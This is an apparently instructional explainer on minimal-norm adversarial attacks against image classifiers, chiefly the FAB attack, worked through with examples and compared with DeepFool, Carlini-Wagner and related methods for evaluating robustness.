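# Minimal-norm adversarial attacks such as FAB, and when their examples leave the original class

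## What a minimal-norm attack asks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers make these examples to find out how much change a model can withstand, mainly with two kinds of attack. A minimal-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, while a fixed-budget attack looks for any change within a preset size limit that does so. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), is a well-known minimal-norm attack.

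### The classifier and the image

A grey-scale picture of a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, has 784 pixels. A classifier receives it as a list x of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier uses x to compute ten scores, one for each digit. These scores are called logits and written f₀(x) to f₉(x), and the predicted class is the digit with the highest one. If the 3 scores 9, the 8 scores 7 and the other digits score less than 7, the prediction is 3, with a gap of 2 over the runner-up. Most networks also apply a function called softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so it never changes the prediction.

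If someone gradually changes the pixels, the classifier's score for 8 may become equal to its initially higher score for 3. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores are tied.

The picture also has a true class, the class people give it when they look at it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write C(x) for the classifier's label and C\*(x) for the correct one. The distinction matters because the two labels can change separately. The classifier may switch to 8 while everyone still sees a 3, or the strokes may change until people read an 8, regardless of the classifier's label. The inputs at which people's answer changes form the true class boundary, but nobody has a formula for it.

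### Measuring the change

An alteration, or perturbation, is a list δ of 784 changes, one per pixel. A norm turns that list into a single size, and each norm gives an attacker a different sort of freedom:

- ℓ0 counts the changed pixels. The attacker may repaint a few pixels completely. (Strictly this is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. The attacker has a total amount to spend and may pile it onto a few pixels or spread it out.
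- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length. Because it squares each change, many faint changes come cheaper than one big one.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may touch every pixel, but none by more than the limit.

Two ways of tampering with the handwritten 3 come out very differently:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
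| Five pixels go from black to white | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |

The five white dots and the faint haze are nearly the same size in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the dots are ten times larger than the haze, and in ℓ0 they are more than 150 times smaller. "The smallest perturbation" is therefore defined only for a chosen norm, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. FAB works in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

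### The two problems side by side

Write y for the correct label of the original image and d for the number of pixels. In the form that Croce and Hein use, the minimal-norm problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{l \neq y} f_l(x+\delta) \ge f_y(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

A minimal-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes some wrong class score at least as high as y while keeping every pixel between black and white. Any wrong class will do, unless the attack is targeted, meaning that it specifies one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first posed the problem for deep networks, in ℓ2 and in targeted form. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on simpler models back to 2004 and to linear spam filters, though that early work allowed changes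 as large as rewriting a whole e-mail and did not specifically look for small ones.

The fixed-budget problem swaps the goal and the condition:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here ε is the budget and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to y. The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). It finds the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a step that way, moves the image back within the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images it still gets right after such an attack.

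A fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss after it crosses the decision boundary, for as long as the budget ε allows. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls these "maximum-confidence" attacks. For a single image, a fixed-budget attack reports only whether it found an error within ε, while a minimal-norm attack reports the distance to the closest error it found.

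The fixed-budget problem is also used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts it inside a larger problem, in which the developer picks the model's parameters so that the loss stays low even after an attacker has raised it as far as the budget permits. In practice, the developer repeatedly runs PGD on the training images and trains the model on the perturbed versions with their correct labels, a procedure called adversarial training. The idea goes back to the first papers on the subject, but according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), it was impractical at first because every round of training needed a computationally heavy constrained optimisation.

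### A classifier with straight boundaries

The minimal-norm problem for a linear classifier is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the image has only two pixels and the gap between the correct class and the runner-up is still 2. The gap closes by 3 for each unit of change in pixel A and by 4 for each unit in pixel B, so the weight vector is (3, 4). To reach the boundary, the attacker needs changes a and b that satisfy 3a + 4b = 2. Which pair is smallest depends on the norm.

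In ℓ∞ the distance is the larger of the two changes, so the attacker changes both pixels by the same amount t. Then 7t = 2, and the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. In ℓ1 the distance is the sum of the two changes, so the attacker changes only pixel B, which has the larger weight. Then 4b = 2, and the distance is 2/4. In ℓ2 the shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector. This gives the perturbation (0.24, 0.32), whose length is 2/5.

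The gap is 2 each time and only the denominator changes. The 7 is the ℓ1 norm of the weights (3 + 4), the 4 is their ℓ∞ norm (the larger entry), and the 5 is their ℓ2 norm (√(9 + 16)). The denominator is the dual norm of the one that measures the perturbation: the most that a perturbation of size 1 can close the gap. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own; in general the pair satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. So the distance to a linear boundary is the score gap divided by the dual norm of the weights. (ℓ0 falls outside the rule. Here one changed pixel is enough, so the distance is 1.)

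All this assumes that each pixel can change as much as the attack needs. If pixel B can change by only 0.3 before it reaches black or white, it closes 1.2 of the gap, and pixel A has to change by about 0.27 to close the other 0.8. The ℓ1 distance rises from 0.5 to about 0.57.

With 784 pixels again, the minimal distance can be very small. If every pixel has a weight of 0.1 and the gap is still 2, the weights add up to 78.4. The ℓ∞ distance is then 2/78.4, roughly 0.026, or between six and seven of the 255 steps from black to white in an ordinary image file. These hundreds of faint changes add up because they all push in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* emphasizes that linear classifiers, like deep networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

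### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network's boundary is not straight. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, and the formula above is exact within each piece. But there are very many pieces, and the nearest part of the boundary may lie in a different piece from the image. A gradient-based search can stop at a point that is closer to the image than the boundary points around it, but much farther away than another part of the boundary that the search never reached.

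For ReLU networks, deciding whether any misclassified input lies within a given distance is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems in a time that stays manageable as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 minimum, where n is the number of neurons. The other problem, finding the worst loss within a fixed box, is also NP-hard, as *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves.

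Attacks are therefore heuristics, and the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If an attack finds a misclassified version of the 3 at distance 1.4, it may have missed another at 0.9. A lower bound requires a proof that no error exists within some radius.

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, so they don't establish how far an attack's result is from the true minimum on a typical image. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured this on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for exact methods. They ran Carlini and Wagner's minimal-norm attack on ten images, towards each of the nine wrong digits, and then used a verifier (a program that can prove there are no errors within a given radius) to search for the true minimum. In ℓ∞ the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases.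 The attack's distance in those cases averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038, with an average gap of about 12%. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower, because the gradient had first led the search away from the nearest error. The gap in the 52 unfinished cases is unknown and could be smaller or larger. The same method gave unusually firm evidence that adversarial training increases the true minimum. Across 35 cases that the verifier finished on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, it rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

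Lower bounds tend to be looser. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares certified lower bounds with exact minimum distances on small MNIST networks. In ℓ∞, the best bound was less than half the true distance. On networks of this size, an attack's estimate is usually closer to the true distance than a certified bound is, but it comes with no guarantee.

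Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though misclassified inputs lie close by. Croce and Hein give the example of a network that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, PGD left it with a robust accuracy of 90.2%. When logits are very large, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of practically 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a million changes no predictions, but it lowered PGD's figure to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB uses differences between logits, which do not saturate in this way, and it left 0.3%, which shows that the network had almost no robustness to begin with.

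### From distances to a curve

A minimal-norm attack returns a distance for every image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget ε. Let d(x) be the distance the attack found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier was already wrong on x. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε, and plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole evaluation method on this curve.

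Suppose five test images have distances 0, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, where it equals ordinary accuracy, then 60% at ε = 1, 40% at 1.5, 20% at 2 and zero at 2.4. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε is the average distance, here 1.18. PGD would need a separate run for each ε, although an evaluator can skip images that already failed at a smaller one. An attack can overestimate these distances but not underestimate them, so its curve lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

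### Whose label the constraint names

The condition in the minimal-norm problem depends only on the classifier's scores for the altered image and on the label y, a constant fixed by what people saw in the original image. It does not include C\*(x + δ), the class that people would give the altered image.

Szegedy and colleagues reasonably assumed that imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows. In the fixed-budget problem, a person can at least try to enforce this by choosing a small ε, and Mądry and colleagues say that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity. The minimal-norm problem has no such limit, so if the nearest tie between two scores is far from the original image, the attack will go that far. It could close the open loops of the 3 until every reader saw an 8 and the classifier correctly labeled it 8, and the image would still meet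 every condition of the problem.

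## How FAB searches for the nearest misclassified input

FAB repeatedly approximates the curved decision boundary with a flat one, finds the nearest point on it, and moves there. DeepFool, an older attack, does the same to find a misclassified input quickly, but it stops at the first one it finds, which may be much farther from the original input than necessary. Croce and Hein therefore kept the flat approximation and changed much of the rest.

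### DeepFool

Let x be the original image, y its correct label and z the current point in the search. For each wrong class l, the score gap between l and y is g_l(z) = f_l(z) − f_y(z). It is negative when y scores higher than l and zero on the boundary between the two classes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the fact that the minimal-norm problem is easy for a linear classifier. At each point of the search they linearise the network: they replace each score with the linear function that has the same value and the same gradient at z. The boundary between l and y then becomes a flat surface, the set of points z′ that satisfy

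$$g_l(z) + \nabla g_l(z)\cdot(z'-z) = 0 .$$

DeepFool approximates each class boundary as flat, using the gradient ∇g_l(z) as the weight vector of a linear classifier. It computes the distance from z to each of these flat boundaries and steps onto the nearest one. If the classifier's label is still correct, it linearises again at the new point and takes another step. With two classes, this is Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by following its tangents. The search often converges to a point exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool finishes by multiplying the whole perturbation by 1.02 to get across it.

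A two-pixel example shows the weakness. Suppose there is only one wrong class, and its gap is g(z) = z₁² + z₂ − 1. The original x is (0.5, 0), where the gap is −0.75. The gradient is (2z₁, 1), which equals (1, 1) at x, so the flat boundary is the line z₁ + z₂ = 1.25. Its nearest point to x in ℓ2 is (0.875, 0.375), at a distance of 0.75/√2, or about 0.530. The true gap there is 0.875² + 0.375 − 1 = 0.141, which is positive, so the classifier is wrong and DeepFool stops after one step. The factor of 1.02 then increases the distance to 0.541.

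The real boundary is the curve z₂ = 1 − z₁². The squared distance from x to a point on this curve, (z₁ − 0.5)² + (1 − z₁²)², is smallest where 2z₁³ − z₁ − 0.5 = 0. This gives z₁ ≈ 0.885 and z₂ ≈ 0.217, a point only 0.442 from x. DeepFool did not find this point because the gap becomes more sensitive to the first pixel as that pixel gets brighter. The two pixels affect the gap equally at x, but near the boundary the first has almost twice the effect of the second.

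More steps would not necessarily have helped. Each DeepFool step is the shortest route from z to the flat boundary, but after the first step z is no longer x, and nothing in the procedure keeps the sum of the steps short. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations.

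On a small MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.20 times the ℓ2 length of the image, compared with 0.25 for the method of Szegedy and colleagues. Each took 110 milliseconds to compute, instead of more than four seconds. On GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average ratio was 0.0019. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, needed perturbations about 25 times as large to fool the network on 90% of the images. These comparisons show only that DeepFool gave tighter upper bounds on the distance to the nearest misclassified input than the other attacks available in 2015.

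### Choosing a boundary

FAB also begins by linearising the network at z and looking for the nearest flat boundary. The distance to the one for class l is

$$d_l(z) = \frac{|g_l(z)|}{\|\nabla g_l(z)\|_q},$$

where q marks the dual norm, as for a linear classifier. FAB picks the class with the smallest d_l, which need not be the runner-up. If 8 trails the correct digit by 2 and a perturbation of size 1 can close 5 of the gap, its boundary is 0.4 away. If 9 trails by 3 but a perturbation of size 1 can close 10, its boundary is 0.3 away, and FAB heads for 9.

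### Staying inside the pixel box

DeepFool ignores the limits on pixel values when it computes a step, then clips the result. Clipping can leave the point short of the boundary. The linear classifier from the last section had weights 3 and 4, a gap of 2 and a best ℓ2 perturbation of (0.24, 0.32). If pixel B can change by only 0.3, clipping gives (0.24, 0.30), which closes only 1.92 of the gap, so the label stays the same.

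FAB finds the closest point that lies on the flat boundary and respects the limits. Here the perturbation is (0.267, 0.30), and the ℓ2 distance rises only from 0.400 to 0.401.

With many pixels, the ℓ2 calculation works the same way. Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight and stops if it reaches black or white, while the others keep moving until the gap closes. In ℓ∞, all pixels with a nonzero weight move at the same speed. In ℓ1, the pixels with the largest weights move first, each as far as it can. The algorithm sorts the pixels to find which ones hit their limits, so the computation grows as d log d for d pixels. Unless the network is shallow, this is far less computation than running the network.

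Sometimes the flat boundary lies entirely outside the box. If A could change by only 0.2 and B by 0.3, they would close at most 1.8 of the gap of 2. FAB then moves every pixel with nonzero weight as far as the box allows in the direction that narrows the gap. This reaches the corner of the box nearest the boundary, where FAB linearises again.

### The pull towards the original

FAB differs from DeepFool mainly in that it projects both the current point z and the original point x onto the flat boundary. The projections are P(z) and P(x), and the moves that lead to them are δ_z = P(z) − z and δ_x = P(x) − x.

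P(z) is where DeepFool would go, apart from the clipping. P(x) solves the minimal-norm problem with the flat boundary in place of the real one. If the linearisation were accurate everywhere, FAB could jump straight to P(x) and finish. But FAB computed the linearisation at z, and x may be far from z, so the flat boundary near P(x) may be a poor approximation of the real one. The approximation is more trustworthy at P(z), which is closer to z.

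FAB mixes them with a weight α on P(x):

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|\delta_z\|_p}{\|\delta_z\|_p+\|\delta_x\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

When z is close to the boundary, ‖δ_z‖ is small, so α is small and FAB stays near z. When z is farther away, α is larger and the pull towards the original input x is stronger. The cap α_max limits α to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For example, if z is 0.1 from the flat boundary and x is 0.4 from it, α would be 0.2 without the cap, which halves it. Setting α to zero would remove the pull and give a step like DeepFool's.

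### Overshoot and the backward step

A point exactly on the flat boundary may still be on the correct side of the real one. FAB therefore stretches both moves by a factor η, set to 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, before it mixes them. The complete update is

$$z_{\text{new}} = \text{clip}\big[(1-\alpha)(z+\eta\,\delta_z) + \alpha\,(x+\eta\,\delta_x)\big],$$

where "clip" returns any pixel that the overshoot has pushed below 0 or above 1 to its limit.

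FAB then asks the classifier for the label of z_new. If it is wrong, FAB records the point, provided it is closer to x than any error it has found so far. DeepFool would end here. FAB instead takes a backward step along the straight line to the original:

$$z \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\,z_{\text{new}}, \qquad \beta = 0.9 .$$

The backward step removes a tenth of the perturbation. FAB then linearises the network at the resulting point, which may lie on either side of the boundary, and continues the search from there. If z_new still has the correct label, FAB continues from z_new without a backward step. It repeats this process for a fixed number of iterations, 100 in most of Croce and Hein's experiments. Because the search follows the boundary, it can find several misclassified inputs, each closer to the original than the last.

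### Two iterations by hand

In the earlier example, g(z) = z₁² + z₂ − 1 and x = (0.5, 0), with distance measured in ℓ2. At the start z equals x, so the two projections coincide at DeepFool's point, (0.875, 0.375), and α makes no difference. The overshoot lengthens the move from 0.375 to 0.394 in each pixel and takes FAB to (0.894, 0.394). The gap there is 0.193, so the point is misclassified. FAB records a distance of 0.557, which at this stage is larger than DeepFool's.

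The backward step leads to (0.854, 0.354). The gap is 0.084, so this point is still misclassified. The gradient is now (1.709, 1), with a length of 1.980. The distance from z to the new flat boundary is 0.0843/1.980 = 0.0426. At x, the linearised gap is

0.0843 − 1.709 × 0.354 − 0.354 = −0.876,

so x is 0.876/1.980 = 0.442 from the same flat boundary. The weight α is 0.0426/(0.0426 + 0.4422) = 0.088, just below the cap.

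With overshoot, the move from z ends at (0.816, 0.332) and the move from x ends at (0.901, 0.235). FAB averages these two endpoints with weights 0.912 and 0.088, respectively, which gives (0.823, 0.323). The gap at this point is 0.001, barely positive, and FAB records the new distance, 0.457.

| Point | z₁ | z₂ | Gap | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.750 | 0 |
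| DeepFool, before its overshoot | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.530 |
| FAB, first iteration | 0.894 | 0.394 | 0.193 | 0.557 |
| After the backward step | 0.854 | 0.354 | 0.084 | 0.501 |
| FAB, second iteration | 0.823 | 0.323 | 0.001 | 0.457 |
| Nearest boundary point | 0.885 | 0.217 | 0 | 0.442 |

After the second iteration, both pixels have still risen by the same amount. FAB has come straight back towards x without changing direction, and the formula for α explains why. The current point was beyond the flat boundary and x was in front of it, so δ_z and δ_x pointed in opposite directions. The mixture multiplies each move by a weight proportional to the length of the other, and they cancel, overshoot included. All that remains is the point where the straight line from z to x crosses the flat boundary. (This holds in ℓ2 if neither the cap nor the box interferes.)

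The direction changes when an iteration starts on the correct side. The next backward step leads to (0.791, 0.291), where the gap is −0.084 and both moves point towards the boundary, so they no longer cancel. The small weight on P(x) now moves the point sideways, towards the part of the boundary nearest x. The third iteration reaches (0.836, 0.310) at a distance of 0.4575, slightly more than the smallest so far, 0.4571, so FAB keeps the old point. The fourth iteration reaches (0.844, 0.297) and lowers the smallest distance to 0.454.

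In the second iteration of this example, FAB gave P(x) a weight of only 0.088, even though that point, (0.882, 0.223), was misclassified and almost as close to the original input as the true minimum. A larger weight would have been better on a boundary this smooth, but a network's boundary may bend many times between z and P(x).

### Random restarts

The steps so far are deterministic, so FAB always follows the same path from x and may end at a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. To search elsewhere, it can restart from a random point around x. The radius is half the smallest distance found so far or half a preset ε, whichever is smaller. If FAB has found no misclassified input yet, the radius is half of ε. The pull and the backward step still lead towards x, not the new starting point.

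How much extra starts help depends heavily on the model. Croce and Hein attacked 500 MNIST images in ℓ2 and measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, at a perturbation size of 1.5. On an ordinarily trained network, robust accuracy was 7.8% with one start and 7.0% with 100. On a network adversarially trained in ℓ∞, it was 47.0% with one start, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with 100. For the second network, the estimate from one start was therefore almost four times the estimate from 100.

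### The final search

The best point from all these runs, x_out, usually lies slightly beyond the boundary, partly because of the overshoot. Let s be the class the classifier gives x_out. The gap g_s is positive at x_out and negative at x. If the scores are continuous, the gap must be zero somewhere on the line between them, and that point is closer to x than x_out is.

To estimate where, suppose the gap changes linearly along the line. At a fraction t of the way from x to x_out it is

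$$g_s(x) + t\,\big(g_s(x_{\text{out}})-g_s(x)\big).$$

Setting this to zero gives t = −g_s(x) / (g_s(x_out) − g_s(x)). The crossing point is therefore

$$x^{*} = x_{\text{out}} - \frac{g_s(x_{\text{out}})}{g_s(x_{\text{out}})-g_s(x)}\,(x_{\text{out}}-x).$$

The denominator is the difference of the two gaps. Croce and Hein print their sum, which appears to be a sign error. If the gap is −2 at x and 0.5 at x_out, the difference is 2.5, and the formula gives a point one fifth of the way from x_out back to x. The gap is zero at that point if it changes linearly. The sum is −1.5, which would give a point beyond x_out by a third of the distance between x and x_out, farther from both x and the boundary.

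A network's gap is not linear along the line, so FAB repeats the calculation three times. If the new point is misclassified, it replaces x_out. Otherwise it replaces x as the inner end of the line. After the two iterations worked above, the search places the crossing at a distance of 0.4566, compared with 0.4571 for x_out. But the gap in that example curves upwards along the line, so each linear estimate falls just short of the boundary and is still classified correctly, and x_out never changes. If the gap curved downwards, each estimate would be misclassified and would bring x_out closer. The final search cannot correct a poor direction in either case.

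### Why the scale of the scores doesn't matter

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each of them, changes neither its predictions nor FAB's output. Following one iteration of FAB is enough to prove that its output stays the same.

The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so every gap g_l becomes a·g_l and every gradient ∇g_l becomes a·∇g_l. This multiplies the equation of each flat boundary by a, which leaves the surface unchanged. In the distance d_l, the factor a appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, so FAB chooses the same class. The projections depend only on the surface, the box and the two points, so they are unchanged, and the moves, α and the new point are too. The classifier gives that point the same label, so FAB makes the same decision about the backward step. By induction,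 every later iteration is identical, and so is every restart that uses the same random numbers. The final search uses the gaps only as a ratio, so a cancels there too.

This property explains why FAB succeeded on the CIFAR-10 network whose huge logits stalled PGD. FAB also has no step size to tune, since the distance to the flat boundary determines the length of each move. It does have three parameters, α_max, η and β, and Croce and Hein used the same values for all three norms. For Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, they changed α_max to 0.05 and η to 1.3.

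The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the implementation of FAB in Torchattacks, an attack library, leaves a pixel unchanged in ℓ2 and ℓ1 if its weight in the flat boundary is smaller than 10⁻⁸. Dividing the logits by a million would therefore leave unchanged every pixel whose weight had been below 0.01.

### Cost, and many classes

Each iteration takes a forward pass through the network to compute the scores at z, a backward pass to compute the gradients, and another forward pass to check the label of the new point. With 100 iterations and 100 starts, this comes to 20,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes per image, plus a few forward passes for the final search. Croce and Hein's runs on 1,000 MNIST images took 161 seconds with ten starts and 1,613 seconds with 100. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a larger network, they took 1,209 and 12,093 seconds.

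Counting one backward pass somewhat understates the computation, because FAB needs a gradient for every class to find the nearest boundary. One pass can in principle compute them all, but Torchattacks runs a separate pass for each class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, even storing the gradients takes a lot of memory. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the gradients for a single image have about 150 million entries.

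Croce and Hein therefore also wrote a targeted version. It chooses one wrong class t in advance and projects onto the flat boundary between t and the correct class y, so it needs only the gradient of f_t − f_y, however many classes there are. The target only guides the search, so FAB still counts a point that ends up in a third class as an error. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest score on the original image, and later runs target the next-highest classes in order.

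Besides saving memory, the targeted version almost always left a lower robust accuracy than the ordinary version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet when its targets came from the ten highest-scoring classes. On MNIST, the ordinary version was almost always better. A likely reason for the gains is that a fixed target makes FAB search parts of the boundary that it would otherwise skip because another class seemed slightly closer at the start.

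### FAB as people run it

Many evaluators run FAB as part of AutoAttack, a package of several attacks with fixed settings. Croce's (2019) FAB code for AutoAttack differs from the published algorithm in ways that affect the distances it finds. It omits the final search. It places every random start at half the preset ε from the original, even if an earlier run found a closer error. Once a run finds an error within ε, the code skips that image in later restarts, so they cannot find a closer one.

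If the closest misclassified input it finds lies beyond ε, the code discards it and returns the original image. This suits an evaluator who wants robust accuracy at a single ε. Someone who wants the whole robustness curve could raise ε until it covers every distance, but then the first success on each image would end the search for a closer one, and restarts would no longer help. Torchattacks handles ε the same way and runs ten iterations by default instead of 100. In their original repository, Croce and Hein describe ε only as defining the region from which the random starting points come.

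AutoAttack's version of FAB returns only adversarial examples within ε of the original image, whereas the published algorithm has no such limit. Two people who run "FAB" on the same model can therefore get examples at different distances from the originals.

### What each addition contributes

Croce and Hein compared variants of FAB with DeepFool on one model, the MNIST network adversarially trained in ℓ∞, and measured perturbations in the same norm. A variant with the pull towards the original but no backward step gave lower robust accuracy than DeepFool. With the backward step included, the attack was weaker when α was set to zero than when it was capped at 0.1, both with one start and with 100. The full attack with 100 starts was the strongest.

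The differences are largest at high budgets. At ε = 0.2, robust accuracy was 95.2% under DeepFool and 93.9% under FAB with 100 starts. At ε = 0.35, it was 89.8% under DeepFool, while under FAB it was 48.7% with one start, 32.0% with ten and 23.8% with 100. A single start therefore accounted for more than half of FAB's total improvement over DeepFool at that budget.

The comparison supports the pull, the backward step and the restarts, but it doesn't isolate the exact projection, the overshoot in every iteration or the final search. It also concerns a network on which DeepFool does unusually badly. The average distances, which Croce and Hein published in 2019 and 2020, cover more models:

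| Model | ℓ∞: DeepFool | ℓ∞: FAB | ℓ2: DeepFool | ℓ2: Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2: FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.078 | 0.066 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained in ℓ∞ | 0.508 | 0.326 | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained in ℓ2 | 0.249 | 0.170 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in ℓ∞ | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
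| CIFAR-10, trained in ℓ2 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

FAB's distances are shorter than DeepFool's in all twelve comparisons. In ℓ2, FAB and Carlini and Wagner's attack differ by 5% or less on five of the six models, and FAB has a clear advantage only on the MNIST network trained in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues' 2018 elastic-net attack finds shorter perturbations on average for the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 5.79 against FAB's 6.03 and 7.94 against 8.05. The averages leave out images on which an attack failed, so failing on the hardest images could make an attack look better than it is.

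A simple bound shows that DeepFool's average perturbation of 0.508 on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network is too large. Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. The network gives that rectangle a single label, which is wrong for at least nine of the ten digits, so the true ℓ∞ minimum for images of those digits is at most 0.5. FAB's average of 0.326 is below this bound, but it is still almost a third of the distance from black to white.

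## Other methods of finding the smallest perturbation

FAB and DeepFool estimate where the decision boundary is and move to it. Most other minimal-norm attacks take many small gradient steps, so they need a rule for balancing changing the classifier's answer with staying close to the original image. The attacks in this section differ mainly in that rule.

Let the lead m(δ) be the correct class's score at x + δ minus the highest score of any other class. The lead is positive when the classifier is right, zero on the decision boundary and negative when the classifier is wrong.

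### A penalty with a fixed weight

Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the two aims together and minimises the sum by gradient descent. In ℓ2 the sum is

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(\delta),\,0\big).$$

The second term penalises a correct classification, and the weight c sets how much this penalty matters relative to distance. To keep pixels between black and white, the attack writes each one as (tanh w + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can be any real number.

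The linear classifier from the first section shows what c does. Its weights were 3 and 4, the lead was 2, and the nearest boundary point was 0.4 away in ℓ2. Moving a distance t along the weight vector lowers the lead by 5t, so up to the boundary the sum is t² + c(2 − 5t), whose slope is zero at t = 2.5c. If c is 0.1, the descent stops at t = 0.25, where the correct class still leads by 0.75, and the attack fails. If c is at least 0.16, the minimum is exactly at the boundary, because the sum falls until that point and then rises once only the distance term is left.

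The smallest sufficient c differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search. It raises c after a run that fails, lowers it after one that succeeds, and repeats the whole descent. A c that is too large does no harm in the linear example, but in a network it means distance has almost no effect on the early steps, and the search may cross the boundary far from the point nearest the original image.

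The repeated runs take a lot of computation. Pintor and colleagues set the attack to try nine values of c with up to 250 steps each, but compared all attacks after 1,000 forward passes, enough for only four full runs. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially in ℓ∞, its median ℓ2 distance was then 4.22, compared with 1.23 for the best attack.

### Adjusting the weight during the search

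Rony and colleagues' ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, 2021) corrects the weight within a single run. In the textbook version of this method, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\max\big(0,\ \mu+\rho\,m(\delta)\big)^2 ,$$

where μ is the current weight and ρ controls how quickly it changes. The penalty pulls towards the boundary with a strength of μ + ρm, or zero if that is negative. After each stage, this strength becomes the new μ. The weight therefore grows while the classifier is still right and shrinks once it is wrong.

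In the linear example, the weight should end at 0.16. Starting from μ = 0.1 with ρ = 0.08, the first stage settles at a strength of 0.13 and a distance of 0.325. The second reaches a strength of 0.145 and a distance of 0.363, and the third reaches 0.1525 and 0.381. Each stage halves the remaining gap, so the distance converges to 0.4 without a restart. ALMA uses a different penalty function and takes only one gradient step between updates of the weight. It also divides the lead by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.

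Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), which Matyasko and Chau introduced in 2021, also updates the perturbation and the weight together. It changes the perturbation to decrease the weighted sum and the weight to increase it, so the penalty grows until the classifier makes an error.

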